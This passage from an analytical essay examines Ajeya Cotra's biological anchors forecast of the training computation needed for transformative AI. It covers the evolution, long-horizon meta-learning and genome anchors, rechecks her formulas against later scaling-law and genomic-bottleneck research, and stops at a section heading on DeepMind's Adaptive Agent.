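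Kosoy's conclusion seems the most useful for the evolution anchor. If researchers quickly find the best available algorithm for each amount of computation, and natural selection could not find algorithms that researchers can't, then the total computation evolution used is an upper bound on what researchers will need. They will need less if natural selection's methods were poor. The same reasoning does not justify Cotra's estimates for brain-sized networks, because future algorithms might need a very different amount of computation for a network of that size.

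### A ceiling or an estimate

Cotra used 10^41 FLOP as the median of one of her six hypotheses, not as an upper bound. Even under that hypothesis, the probability that training would take more is about 50 per cent. People who call the evolution anchor an upper bound mean that training probably needs no more computation than the hypothesis as a whole would predict.

She imagined several ways engineers might use this much computation. They might train a model that performs 10^18 FLOP per subjective second, a hundred times her central figure for a transformative model. They might train a smaller model on far more data than current trends suggest it would need, or let the model grow during training, as animals' brains did during evolution.

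Having argued that engineers should do much better than natural selection, Cotra could have lowered the median, just as she had raised the lifetime anchor's. She left it alone partly to make up for the DNA and the precursors of neurons missing from her count, and she gave three other reasons:

- She wanted to keep the report simple.
- Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon estimate of 10^38 FLOP. This would have been odd, since the evolution anchor is for a world in which engineers' methods work less well than gradient descent does now.
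- Some machine-learning researchers would argue that training needs even more than evolution used. She disagreed, but thought the hypothesis should allow for it.

Only the lower tail of the distribution reflects the possible savings. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that the median is not her best estimate of how much computation engineers would need to match evolution's result.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra gave the evolution anchor too much weight. He thought gradient descent was much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that engineers could skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into their systems. He reduced the anchor's probability from 10 per cent to 3 per cent in his main adaptation of her model, and to 5 per cent in a version that reflected his wider uncertainty.

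In all of Hobbhahn's versions, as in Cotra's, the probabilities of the six hypotheses add up to 90 per cent, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that none of the six would be enough. Hobbhahn moved probability from the evolution and genome anchors to the other four. He therefore argued that engineers would probably need much less than 10^41 FLOP, but did not raise the probability that they would need more.

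The evidence supports using the evolution anchor as a loose ceiling, but not as an estimate. Gradients, smaller populations, cleaner tests and human knowledge could all let engineers use less computation than natural selection did, and no one has shown that engineers would lose most of these advantages when training a model to learn. The ceiling is less secure than the comparison of search methods suggests, because it also assumes that the engineers' search includes a workable design. If it doesn't, even far more than 10^41 FLOP might not be enough.

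## Estimating the cost of training a model to learn as people do

Under the long-horizon hypothesis, engineers can avoid repeating evolution's search by training one large network to learn quickly. The amount of computation this meta-learning needs depends heavily on how much experience each training example must contain.

### How a network can learn to learn

Meta-learning has two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which slowly changes a model's parameters. In the inner loop, the parameters stay fixed while the model works on a new task and gets better at it. The outer loop favours parameters that help the model learn well in the inner loop.

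Duan, Schulman and colleagues built a small system of this kind in *RL^2* (2016). They used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its internal state, from one step to the next as a form of memory. One of its tasks was to play a row of slot machines, each with a different, unknown chance of paying out. At each step, the network received its last choice and the resulting reward, updated its internal state and chose a machine.

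The parameters stayed fixed during each game, so any improvement had to come from the internal state. Before the next game, the program reset that state and drew new chances for every machine. Between batches of games, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward per game. Memorising a good machine was useless because the best one changed every time, so the network had to try several, keep track of the results and settle on a good one. Nobody programmed it to explore; as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the need to explore follows from the goal of earning as much as possible over the whole series.

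With ten pulls on five machines, the trained network won 6.7 times on average. Choosing at random won 5.0 times, and the Gittins index, a mathematical strategy that is optimal for a closely related problem, won 6.6 times. On the hardest version, with 500 pulls on 50 machines, the network won about 439 times and the Gittins index 464. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so it could have played better, but the outer loop had not found the right parameters.

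The researchers also trained a network to find a target in a maze from images of its surroundings. It practised on 1,000 small mazes, with two attempts at each. In 1,000 new mazes, its successful first attempts took 52 steps on average and its second attempts took 39. It usually went straight back to the target, but sometimes it searched for the target again.

The maze experiment's settings allowed up to 5,000 updates of 50,000 steps each, or 250 million steps. This training produced a network that could learn its way around a small maze in about 50 steps. Cotra's estimate applies the same tradeoff, long training in exchange for fast learning, to a brain-sized model and to skills that take people months to learn.

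### Why a transformative model would need to learn quickly

Cotra argues for meta-learning because a model cannot take over many jobs, or do research largely by itself, unless it learns new things about as fast as a person. A model doing research could not rely on people for help, because they would be too slow to keep up.

In 2020, models trained by gradient descent were far from learning as people do. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. That text contained much more about almost any topic than any person had seen, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. Cotra suggested that people learn more from each example because they can reason about what it implies, while gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every example.

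She thought some valuable work doesn't require fast learning. She guessed that models trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of the work people do. For customer service, engineers could train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls, and finally on customers' ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Her argument for long training episodes applies only to the ability to learn unfamiliar things.

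### Why training episodes might last for years

Learning to learn tends to have a long effective horizon. In the slot-machine task, one pull reveals almost nothing about how well a network learns, because fast and slow learners both have to guess at first and differ only over a series of pulls. If a skill takes months to learn, it might take months of experience to find out which of two similar models learns it faster.

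Cotra based her estimate of the horizon on how learning evolved in animals. Bees, mice, crows and octopuses can learn things that their ancestors never encountered, and dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She inferred that natural selection had gradually improved this ability by shaping the structure of animals' brains, their motivation and the course of their childhoods. Generations probably lasted several months or years on average, so she used that length as her default horizon.

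This default could easily be too long, because a scientist could probably find out in days which of two mice learned faster.

Noisy feedback and long horizons both mean that a model needs more experience, but a long horizon also means that the steps within each attempt have to happen in order. In an interview with Filan, Cotra gave the example of a program that classifies images but learns only 10 per cent of the time whether it was right. It needs more images, but it can process them all at once. A robot that makes coffee has to walk to the kitchen, boil the water and then pour the coffee before anyone can judge the result, even if that judgment is perfectly accurate.

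Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be as short, because horizons were already growing. In reinforcement learning, engineers set a discount rate that determines how much later rewards count. In 2015, the rates for Atari video games implied that only about the next seven seconds mattered. By 2020, the rates for StarCraft and Dota 2, another strategy game, implied five to ten minutes. (For the Dota program, her report gives about two minutes.)

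She also described two forms long-horizon training might take. Many copies of a model could compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world for several subjective years, which might favour general intelligence much as social life did among our ancestors. Or a model could spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would judge only the finished work.

### Calculating the total

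Cotra calculated the cost of training with this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

- *F* is the computation needed to run the model, in FLOP per subjective second.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- *P* is the number of parameters.
- *K* is a constant, about 1,700, so that *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of training examples.

For *F*, she used her central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She derived *P* from *F* by estimating how often a model uses each parameter. Typical neural networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a model that works at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. For comparison, synapses pass signals 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second.

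Multiplying the two ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which means that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than a human brain has synapses. For *H*, the median under the long-horizon hypothesis is one subjective year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds. The calculation is then:

- 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples
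- 10^16 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^23 FLOP per example
- 3 × 10^23 × 6.5 × 10^14 = about 2 × 10^38 FLOP

This is close to Cotra's median of 10^38. The model would need about 650 trillion subjective years of experience, roughly 200 times the combined experience of everyone who has ever lived, based on Georgia Ray's figures for population and lifespan.

The formula matches Cotra's estimates less closely for shorter horizons. With her median horizons of 32 seconds and 8.8 hours, it gives 2 × 10^32 and 2 × 10^35 FLOP, while her stated medians are 10^31 and 3 × 10^34. She calculated those medians from whole probability distributions, so they need not equal the product of the central values. Epoch AI lists 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones, so a tenfold difference in either direction is not meaningful.

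She also misstates the start of the long-horizon range as 8.8 hours. A median of one year requires it to start at a million seconds, or about 12 days, as in Epoch AI's guide.

Such a run would also take a long time unless the model ran much faster than a person thinks. Cotra told Filan that training often works well with a huge number of examples in parallel and only about 1,000 updates in sequence. If each update required an episode of one subjective year, training would take 1,000 years at human speed, or about five weeks at 10,000 times that speed.

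### More data for each parameter

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that large models need more data than Cotra had assumed. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that when a model's size doubles, its training data should double too. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as an earlier one, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text, and Chinchilla performed better.

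Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes this ratio as the usual rule of thumb and puts the ratio for GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. Cotra's formula gives about two examples per parameter for a transformative model.

At 20 examples per parameter, the model would need 6 × 10^15 examples, and the long-horizon total would rise roughly tenfold to 2 × 10^39 FLOP. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, got a similar answer in a comment on the blogger nostalgebraist's 2022 post about the finding. If data grows in proportion to *P* instead of *P*^0.8, a model 100,000 times as large as existing ones needs ten times as much computation as Cotra's rule implies.

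This discovery about how to train models more efficiently raises the estimate because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparing it with the brain. Better training might let a smaller model do the same work, but her method can't reflect this. nostalgebraist also noted that her probability distribution already gave substantial weight to data growing in proportion to parameters, or even faster, so the finding should change her overall forecast by less than a factor of ten.

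The figure of 20 examples per parameter comes from predicting text, and other tasks may need very different amounts of data. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training to play a simplified version of Dota 2 efficiently as to recognise handwritten digits. If tasks can differ this much, it matters fairly little whether we assume two examples per parameter or 20.

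### Testing the effect of the horizon

Cotra's formula assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the computation. Hilton and colleagues tested this with the handwritten digits. At each step, a network labelled one digit and immediately received a reward if the label was correct. They made the task artificially harder by having the training algorithm also credit each reward to many earlier labels, which had no effect on it. They varied the horizon *h* from 1 to 256 steps.

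The number of labels a network needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy was roughly *a* + *bh*, where *h* is the horizon and *a* and *b* depend on the network. The network needs *a* labels to learn the task with immediate feedback, and another *bh* to work out which action earned a reward. The paper's theory predicts this pattern because noise from misplaced credit increases with the number of actions that share the credit.

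The result supports Cotra's formula when the horizon is long enough for the second part to dominate. For shorter horizons, doubling *h* less than doubles the computation needed. Hilton and colleagues thought it unclear whether the first part is ever negligible in realistic tasks. Their digits were also independent of one another, so a network never had to explore or carry out a plan. The computation needed for tasks that require these skills could follow a different pattern.

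The extrapolation is enormous in any case, because Cotra's long-horizon total is about 10^15 times the computation used to train GPT-3. By comparison, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small training runs in two video games to predict the results of larger ones, and its predictions held for runs with up to 100 times as much computation.

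### Learning a new video game in an hour

Cotra also applied her formula to a much smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumed that learning the game takes about an hour, so *H* is 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would need to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, which has about 10^12 synapses. She settled on at least 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters.

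Her answer was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million at an optimistic 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The formula printed in her report gives a different result, because it uses 10^11, the model's FLOP per subjective second, where the number of parameters should be:

| Parameters in the formula | Training examples | Total, in FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11, as printed | 10^12 | 4 × 10^26 | $4 billion |
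| 3 × 10^9, as in her text | 6.5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million |

The stated answer is therefore correct for the model size she chose, and only the printed formula is wrong. The 2022 finding hardly changes the answer, since 20 examples for each of 3 × 10^9 parameters is 6 × 10^10 examples. The two rules agree at about four billion parameters and differ more as models get larger.

Cotra used this example to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. She knew of no model that could learn a skill that takes a person several minutes to pick up, such as playing a new game. If her formula was right, nobody should have expected one, because no one would spend $200 million on a skill with so little commercial value. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly an eighth of the computation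 in Cotra's example.

The evidence at the time was consistent with the long-horizon hypothesis but did little to confirm it, since meta-learning could also have failed because researchers used the wrong methods or had too few games to train on.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra listed several reasons why engineers might not need such long episodes. One is that people can judge an action before its consequences are known. Children brush their teeth to please their parents, although the benefit comes years later. A model can likewise learn from people's approval of its actions, or by imitating records of how experts work. Learning from approval takes little human effort if judging an action is simpler than choosing it, because engineers can then train a small model to predict people's ratings and use it to score a much larger model as often as they like.

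Long tasks may also break down into short ones. Someone deciding whether to sell a company might start by estimating what it is worth and then how many more customers it could attract. Engineers could train a model on steps like these, run it many times to reach a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through many possible moves and training a network to predict the results of the search.

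What a model learns from short tasks may carry over to longer ones, but it does not always. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic, and could then add numbers of any length. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small language model on four-step tasks until it completed all of them. The model then completed 25 per cent of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. Even when given the correct earlier steps, it chose the right next action only 69 per cent of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50 per cent in the sixteen-step ones. The cause of the failures is uncertain, because the model was very small and longer tasks also gave it more material to keep track of.

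Engineers can lengthen the tasks gradually. *KLong* (2026) split records of long tasks into pieces, trained a language model to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning with increasingly long time limits. The model did substantially better than comparable ones on very long tasks.

Even when a task requires some long-term behaviour, that behaviour may be simple. Cotra imagined a robot that has to learn to control a complicated body and is rewarded only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is difficult, but the robot gets feedback quickly. Learning to keep going left takes longer to test, but is so simple that a few examples might be enough. If one example in 10,000 has a horizon of 10,000 steps and the others have a horizon of one, the average horizon is about two steps.

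OpenAI's Dota 2 program may be a real case of a short horizon being enough for a longer task. By Cotra's account, a game lasts about 20 minutes, but with a horizon of about two minutes, the program still learned to beat people. It was so good at short fights that its mediocre long-term strategy didn't matter much.

Some valuable jobs have fairly short horizons. A venture capitalist may spend a few days deciding whether to invest in a company. It takes years to find out whether the decision was right, but the model does not have to run during that time, and simulating the world should take much less computation than running the model.

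Cotra thought engineers would need years to build the tools and expertise for this. She thought they could more plausibly reduce horizons to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Combining short and long horizons

Most real tasks involve skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player needs reflexes all the time, tactics several times a game and a strategy that lasts until the end. A task's effective horizon depends on how many training examples each kind of skill needs, and Cotra described three views of this.

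The first is that a model learns nearly everything it needs from short examples. A model that learns to predict what comes next, with feedback on every word, might form concepts that it can use for almost anything, and would then need very little training on longer tasks.

On the second view, a significant share of the examples, perhaps 1 or 10 per cent, must be long attempts to learn something. These account for most of the computation even if they are rare. If 1 per cent of the examples last a subjective year and the rest are very short, the average is still about three and a half days.

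The third view is that skills carry over from each timescale to the next, but imperfectly. Cotra modelled this with ten horizons, each ten times as long as the one before, from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction *q* of the examples have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next, and so on, and all the examples left at the end have the longest. If *q* is 0.2, the average horizon is 4.4 years. If *q* is 0.8, the average is 15 minutes. More than half of that 15 minutes comes from examples with the longest horizon, although only about one example in two million has it.

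The table applies each average to a model of the size Cotra assumed.

| Average horizon | Total with Cotra's *P*^0.8 rule, in FLOP | Total with 20 examples per parameter, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 15 minutes (*q* = 0.8) | 6 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^34 |
| 3.5 days (1 per cent of examples last a year) | 2 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^37 |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^39 |
| 4.4 years (*q* = 0.2) | 9 × 10^38 | 8 × 10^39 |

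Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the total by a factor of about 150,000, but nobody knows the value of *q* or whether the model behind it is right. Cotra began her investigation leaning towards the second view and ended it very uncertain. She thought that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that nobody can use horizons to estimate training computation precisely. Running a company seems to have a horizon of months or years, but people learning to do it probably get most of their feedback much sooner, and there is no established way to divide such a job into parts. Measuring the horizon by experiment is also difficult, since even leading laboratories have made mistakes measuring how much data models need.

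The critique suggests leaning towards shorter horizons, because engineers have repeatedly found ways to turn long tasks into short ones. It also proposes estimating the computation for each phase of training separately. For a language model, the first phase would be predicting text, with a horizon of one token, and a later phase would be learning from people's ratings of whole answers. The total would depend on how many long examples a model still needs after it has learned what it can from short ones.

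## Using the size of the genome to lower the cost

Cotra's genome anchor is one way to estimate how many long examples a model needs. The model still does as much computation as a brain-sized network, but training needs only enough long examples to set about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome.

The number of bytes comes from the genome's length, about three billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four values, so it holds two bits, and four pairs make a byte.

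Natural selection could shape later brains mainly by changing which genomes were passed on. Everything else in an adult brain comes from growth and experience, and experience usually gives feedback much sooner than a generation. The size of the genome is therefore a rough limit on how much would need to be learned from feedback that takes a generation to arrive. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra has no short- or medium-horizon version of the anchor because evidence about whether one genome is better than another is sparse, so the analogy makes sense only with long episodes.

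### Reproducing the estimate

Cotra used the same formula as for her other networks, with 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She let the horizon range from one to 32 subjective years. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10^8 seconds. The central values give:

- 1,700 × (7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 = about 2.1 × 10^10 training examples
- 10^16 FLOP per second × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP per example
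- 1.7 × 10^24 × 2.1 × 10^10 = about 4 × 10^34 FLOP

The model would need about 120 billion subjective years of experience, less than a twentieth of the combined experience of everyone who has ever lived. The same calculation for a brain-sized network with a one-year horizon gave 2 × 10^38 FLOP, so the genome anchor reduces the total by a factor of about 5,000. The number of parameters falls by a factor of 400,000, but the total falls by less because smaller models need more examples per parameter under Cotra's rule, and her genome anchor also has longer episodes.

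Cotra gives a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about a twelfth of what her central values imply, and does not explain the difference. (Epoch AI gives an even lower figure, about 10^33.) Her use of whole probability distributions may account for part of the gap, since her medians for the three horizon hypotheses are also lower than the products of their central values, by factors of 2 to 20.

Another possible explanation is that Cotra used the brain-sized network's ratio of about two examples per parameter for the genome anchor too, which would bring it to almost exactly 3 × 10^33. The formula gives about 28 examples per parameter for 750 million parameters. Cotra says that she used the same scaling rule throughout, so this would have to be a slip, and nothing in her text confirms it.

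The later rule of thumb, 20 examples per parameter, gives about 2.6 × 10^34. It raises the estimate for a brain-sized network tenfold but slightly lowers this one, because 750 million parameters is close to the size of models researchers had already trained. For the same reason, uncertainty about how data needs grow with model size matters less here than for the other networks. Cotra's distribution still allows the number of parameters to be a thousand times higher or lower, which would raise or lower the total by a factor of about 250.

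### Two ways to read the hypothesis

Taken literally, the genome anchor implies that, given two to five years, researchers in 2020 could have designed a model that has 750 million parameters and uses as much computation to run as a brain. Cotra was very sceptical of this. Such a model would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, whereas she estimated about 30 for ordinary networks.

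An ordinary network has so many parameters partly because its designers don't need to know how to solve the problem and can leave the details to training. With only one in 400,000 of those parameters, designing the network would be more like conventional programming, and researchers would need to know much more about how brains develop, or discover something equally effective. If this were easy, Cotra argued, they would already have done it for language and games, because it would have saved them a great deal of computation.

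Even with a suitable design, gradient descent might not find good values for the parameters. A small change to a genome can alter a brain in many places at once, so Cotra thought training might need many more examples per parameter than it does for existing networks, or that gradients might not work at all.

In her other reading, she keeps the ordinary brain-sized network and uses the size of the genome only to estimate how many training examples must be long. The network would need about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. If 2.1 × 10^10 of them lasted 5.5 years and the rest a second or so, one example in 30,000 would be long, and the average horizon would be about an hour and a half. Training would again take about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, nearly all of it for the long examples.

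Cotra found this more plausible, but she was still somewhat sceptical and saw no strong reason to prefer the genome to other ways of guessing the share. When she discussed mixtures of horizons, her examples of a significant share were 1 and 10 per cent, which are hundreds or thousands of times higher than the share based on the genome. The size of the genome also limits only how much information evolution's result can contain, and even a small amount of information can take a very long search to find. In addition, an ordinary network has no separate set of 750 million parameters for what it learns from long episodes.

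### The mouse test

Cotra's main evidence against both readings comes from mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. She had estimated that training an ordinary network, smaller than a mouse's brain, to learn new video games in an hour would cost about $200 million. She calculated that it would cost only $2.25 million if the size of the genome determined the cost. At that price, someone probably should have succeeded already, but researchers had tried meta-learning many times without producing such a model.

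Her inputs actually give $2.7 million: 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, 3,600 subjective seconds per example, and 7.5 × 10^8 examples, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. This error hardly matters. A more serious problem is that she assumed one example per parameter here but used her scaling rule for the ordinary network.

| Parameters to train | Cost at one example per parameter | Cost under Cotra's scaling rule |
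|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^9, ordinary network | $11 million | $230 million |
| 7.5 × 10^8, genome anchor | $2.7 million | $77 million |

Under either rule, the genome anchor reduces the computation needed by only a factor of three or four, because the ordinary network has four times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The hundredfold difference that Cotra found comes mostly from using a different rule for each calculation.

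The test is therefore much weaker under her own scaling rule, because if the skill was worth too little for anyone to spend $200 million on it, much the same is true of spending $77 million.

### How much of the genome describes the brain

Cotra counted the entire genome for simplicity. She noted that a more careful estimate would account for what fraction of it matters for brain development and how compact a human-designed equivalent would be. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, though other parts control when and where cells make them. Many genes also do the same work in the brain as in the rest of the body, so there is no clean way to separate the brain's share.

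The answer matters less than one might expect, because the number of examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

| Assumption | Parameters | Total, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of the genome matters | 7.5 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 10 per cent matters | 7.5 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^33 |
| All of it matters | 7.5 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^34 |
| All of it matters, and engineers need 100 times as much space | 7.5 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^36 |

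The lower figures make the mouse test more convincing again. If only 1 per cent of a mouse's genome mattered, training the video-game learner would cost about $2 million even under Cotra's scaling rule, and the lack of such models in 2020 would be harder to explain.

Whatever the share, the genome is far too small to list a human brain's connections. *Lost in translation* compares the genome's 6 × 10^9 bits with the roughly 10^14 bits needed to store one bit per synapse. A nematode's genome is large enough to list its connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's 302 neurons have about 90,000 possible connections, while its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

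Larger animals must therefore inherit rules for growing a brain. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a simple list of the connections in a mouse's brain would fill about 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times the size of its genome. It proposes that the process of growth provides much of the information needed to wire the brain. As a brain grows, its cells divide into a family tree, and closely related cells have similar patterns of gene activity. These patterns form gradients across the tissue that growing nerve fibres can follow.

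Learning supplies more of the detail after birth. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals whose genomes are especially small relative to their brains depend more on experience. So 750 megabytes would be enough for engineers only if they also had a process that does what growth does and a learning procedure that can fill in the rest.

### Compressing artificial networks

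Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could produce a working artificial network. They gave every neuron in a large network a label of ones and zeros. A much smaller "genomic network" received the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Running it for every pair produced all of the large network's connection strengths.

The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the genomic network's imperfect copy as the large network's next starting point. After repeating this many times, they measured how well the large network performed before any further training.

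| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for an ordinary trained network) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for an ordinary trained network) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500-fold | Nearly as good as after training |
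| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to its final level |

These compressions are much smaller than the factor of 400,000 in the genome anchor, but they could increase for larger networks. The smallest possible genomic network grows with the length of the neuron labels, and labels of only 34 bits are enough for ten billion neurons, roughly the number in a human cortex. This doesn't establish that such a small genomic network could describe a useful brain.

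The compressed networks did not learn faster, which is the more important result for the genome anchor. In the photograph task, they started at a higher level and improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level. Shuvaev and colleagues had compressed innate ability, while Cotra's argument is about an inherited ability to learn.

Compression sometimes helped with a new task. A network compressed 92-fold on photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20, as did an uncompressed network trained on the photographs. The simulated cheetah also adapted to stronger gravity faster when its starting network came from a genome. Cheetahs with uncompressed networks had often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, and had to unlearn this first. But a genome for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes.

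The method also did not reduce the computation needed for training. For the digits, the researchers ran 500 rounds with 10,000 images each, equivalent to about 83 passes through the data, while an ordinary network needed about 20 passes. The large network went through ordinary training in every round, so the small genome did not reduce the number of training examples.

Later work has varied what the genome contains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value, and reports that it works better at high compression. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) had already taken an approach closer to Cotra's hypothesis. It uses a small set of rules for how connections change with experience, so the network inherits a way of learning.

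Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether gradient descent can search a space of genomes. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, they trained a genomic network directly on the errors of the larger network it produced. The larger network read a string of ones and zeros and had to report, for example, whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the strings to remember grew longer, the researchers added copies of a module of 20 to 80 neurons, and the genomic network generated the connections from each module to the next.

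With 80 neurons per module and up to 40 digits to remember, there are about 240,000 such connections. Under the settings the paper describes, the genomic network needs only about 3,000 parameters to produce them, and this number barely grows as the task gets harder. The networks it produced solved the same tasks as directly trained ones, and those with small modules withstood random changes to their connections better.

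This is some evidence against Cotra's worry that gradients might fail in such a space, though with some random starting values the genomic networks made no progress for a while. Hamidi and colleagues measured efficiency as the difficulty of the task solved per trainable parameter, which does not show whether a smaller genome needs fewer examples. Their networks also received feedback on tasks only dozens of steps long, while the genome anchor assumes that each example lasts for years.

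## Checking whether efficient learning must be trained for, and at what price

The long-horizon hypothesis and the genome anchor both assume that engineers can produce a fast learner only through long training episodes. In 2022, Cotra described a result that would be evidence of a route requiring less computation. A model trained on several different video games would learn to play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours of experience.

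She also described a result that would suggest engineers don't need meta-learning. If gradient descent could produce good language skills from only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime, it would already learn about as efficiently as people do. She had seen neither result by then, although other people thought they had.

### What Cotra did not count as fast learning

Some of them pointed to few-shot prompting, in which a user shows a language model a few examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. For example, given two English sentences with French translations, it translates a third. Cotra replied that a person who spoke both languages would see the pattern at once. The model can already use English and French, so it has almost nothing left to learn, and the horizon is only the time it takes to read the examples. She wanted to see a model learn a skill it clearly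 lacked, over many rounds of back-and-forth.

Others cited EfficientZero, a program that learns an Atari game from about two hours of play, as proof that gradient descent can learn as quickly as people without meta-learning. But EfficientZero's network learns how the game behaves, for example that the paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal, and the program then searches through possible moves to decide what to do. Cotra therefore compared the two hours with the time a person needs to understand what is going on, which she put at 15 to 60 seconds. By that comparison, EfficientZero was 120 to 480 times slower than a person.

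### Why Cotra came to think meta-learning might be unnecessary

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra saw little evidence that meta-learning takes less computation than she had estimated. The most important reason she came to forecast transformative AI sooner was that she changed her view of what the first transformative models would have to do. In 2020, she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering.

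She reasoned that automated AI research would soon produce the rest. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, and automation made the field ten times as fast, the work would take one year.

Programming also suits models that learn slowly. Developers can train them on public code, companies' private code, records of engineers' keystrokes and exercises generated by smaller models. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it. A coding model could therefore do useful research while staying close to what it had seen in training. Cotra still expected AI to learn entirely new skills efficiently eventually, but she now thought this would probably come after slower learners had greatly accelerated research.

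She also gave separate weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would take only about as much computation as training a roughly brain-sized language model, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Developers could still add reinforcement learning on longer tasks, if that took several orders of magnitude less data than the initial training on text.

One commenter on Cotra's post objected that computing power limits AI research more than labour does. The commenter argued that recent progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge had come mostly from applying simple techniques with a huge amount of computation, and that automated researchers would run out of computation too. Another commenter accepted that models could try out many small changes to architectures and training methods, but doubted that this would produce a learning algorithm much more sample-efficient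 than gradient descent. If so, AI research could speed up for a while without reaching the ability that Cotra now expected later than before.

There is now some evidence that machines can find better learning algorithms. In 2025, DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning rule called DiscoRL, which a computer had discovered by meta-learning. A population of agents played many games while an outer loop adjusted their learning rule to increase the rewards they earned. The rule outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

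This is an improvement, but the learning is still slow. The usual Atari benchmark gives an agent 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play. DiscoRL shows that researchers can automate some of the work of designing algorithms, but an agent that needs weeks of practice is still far from passing Cotra's test.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

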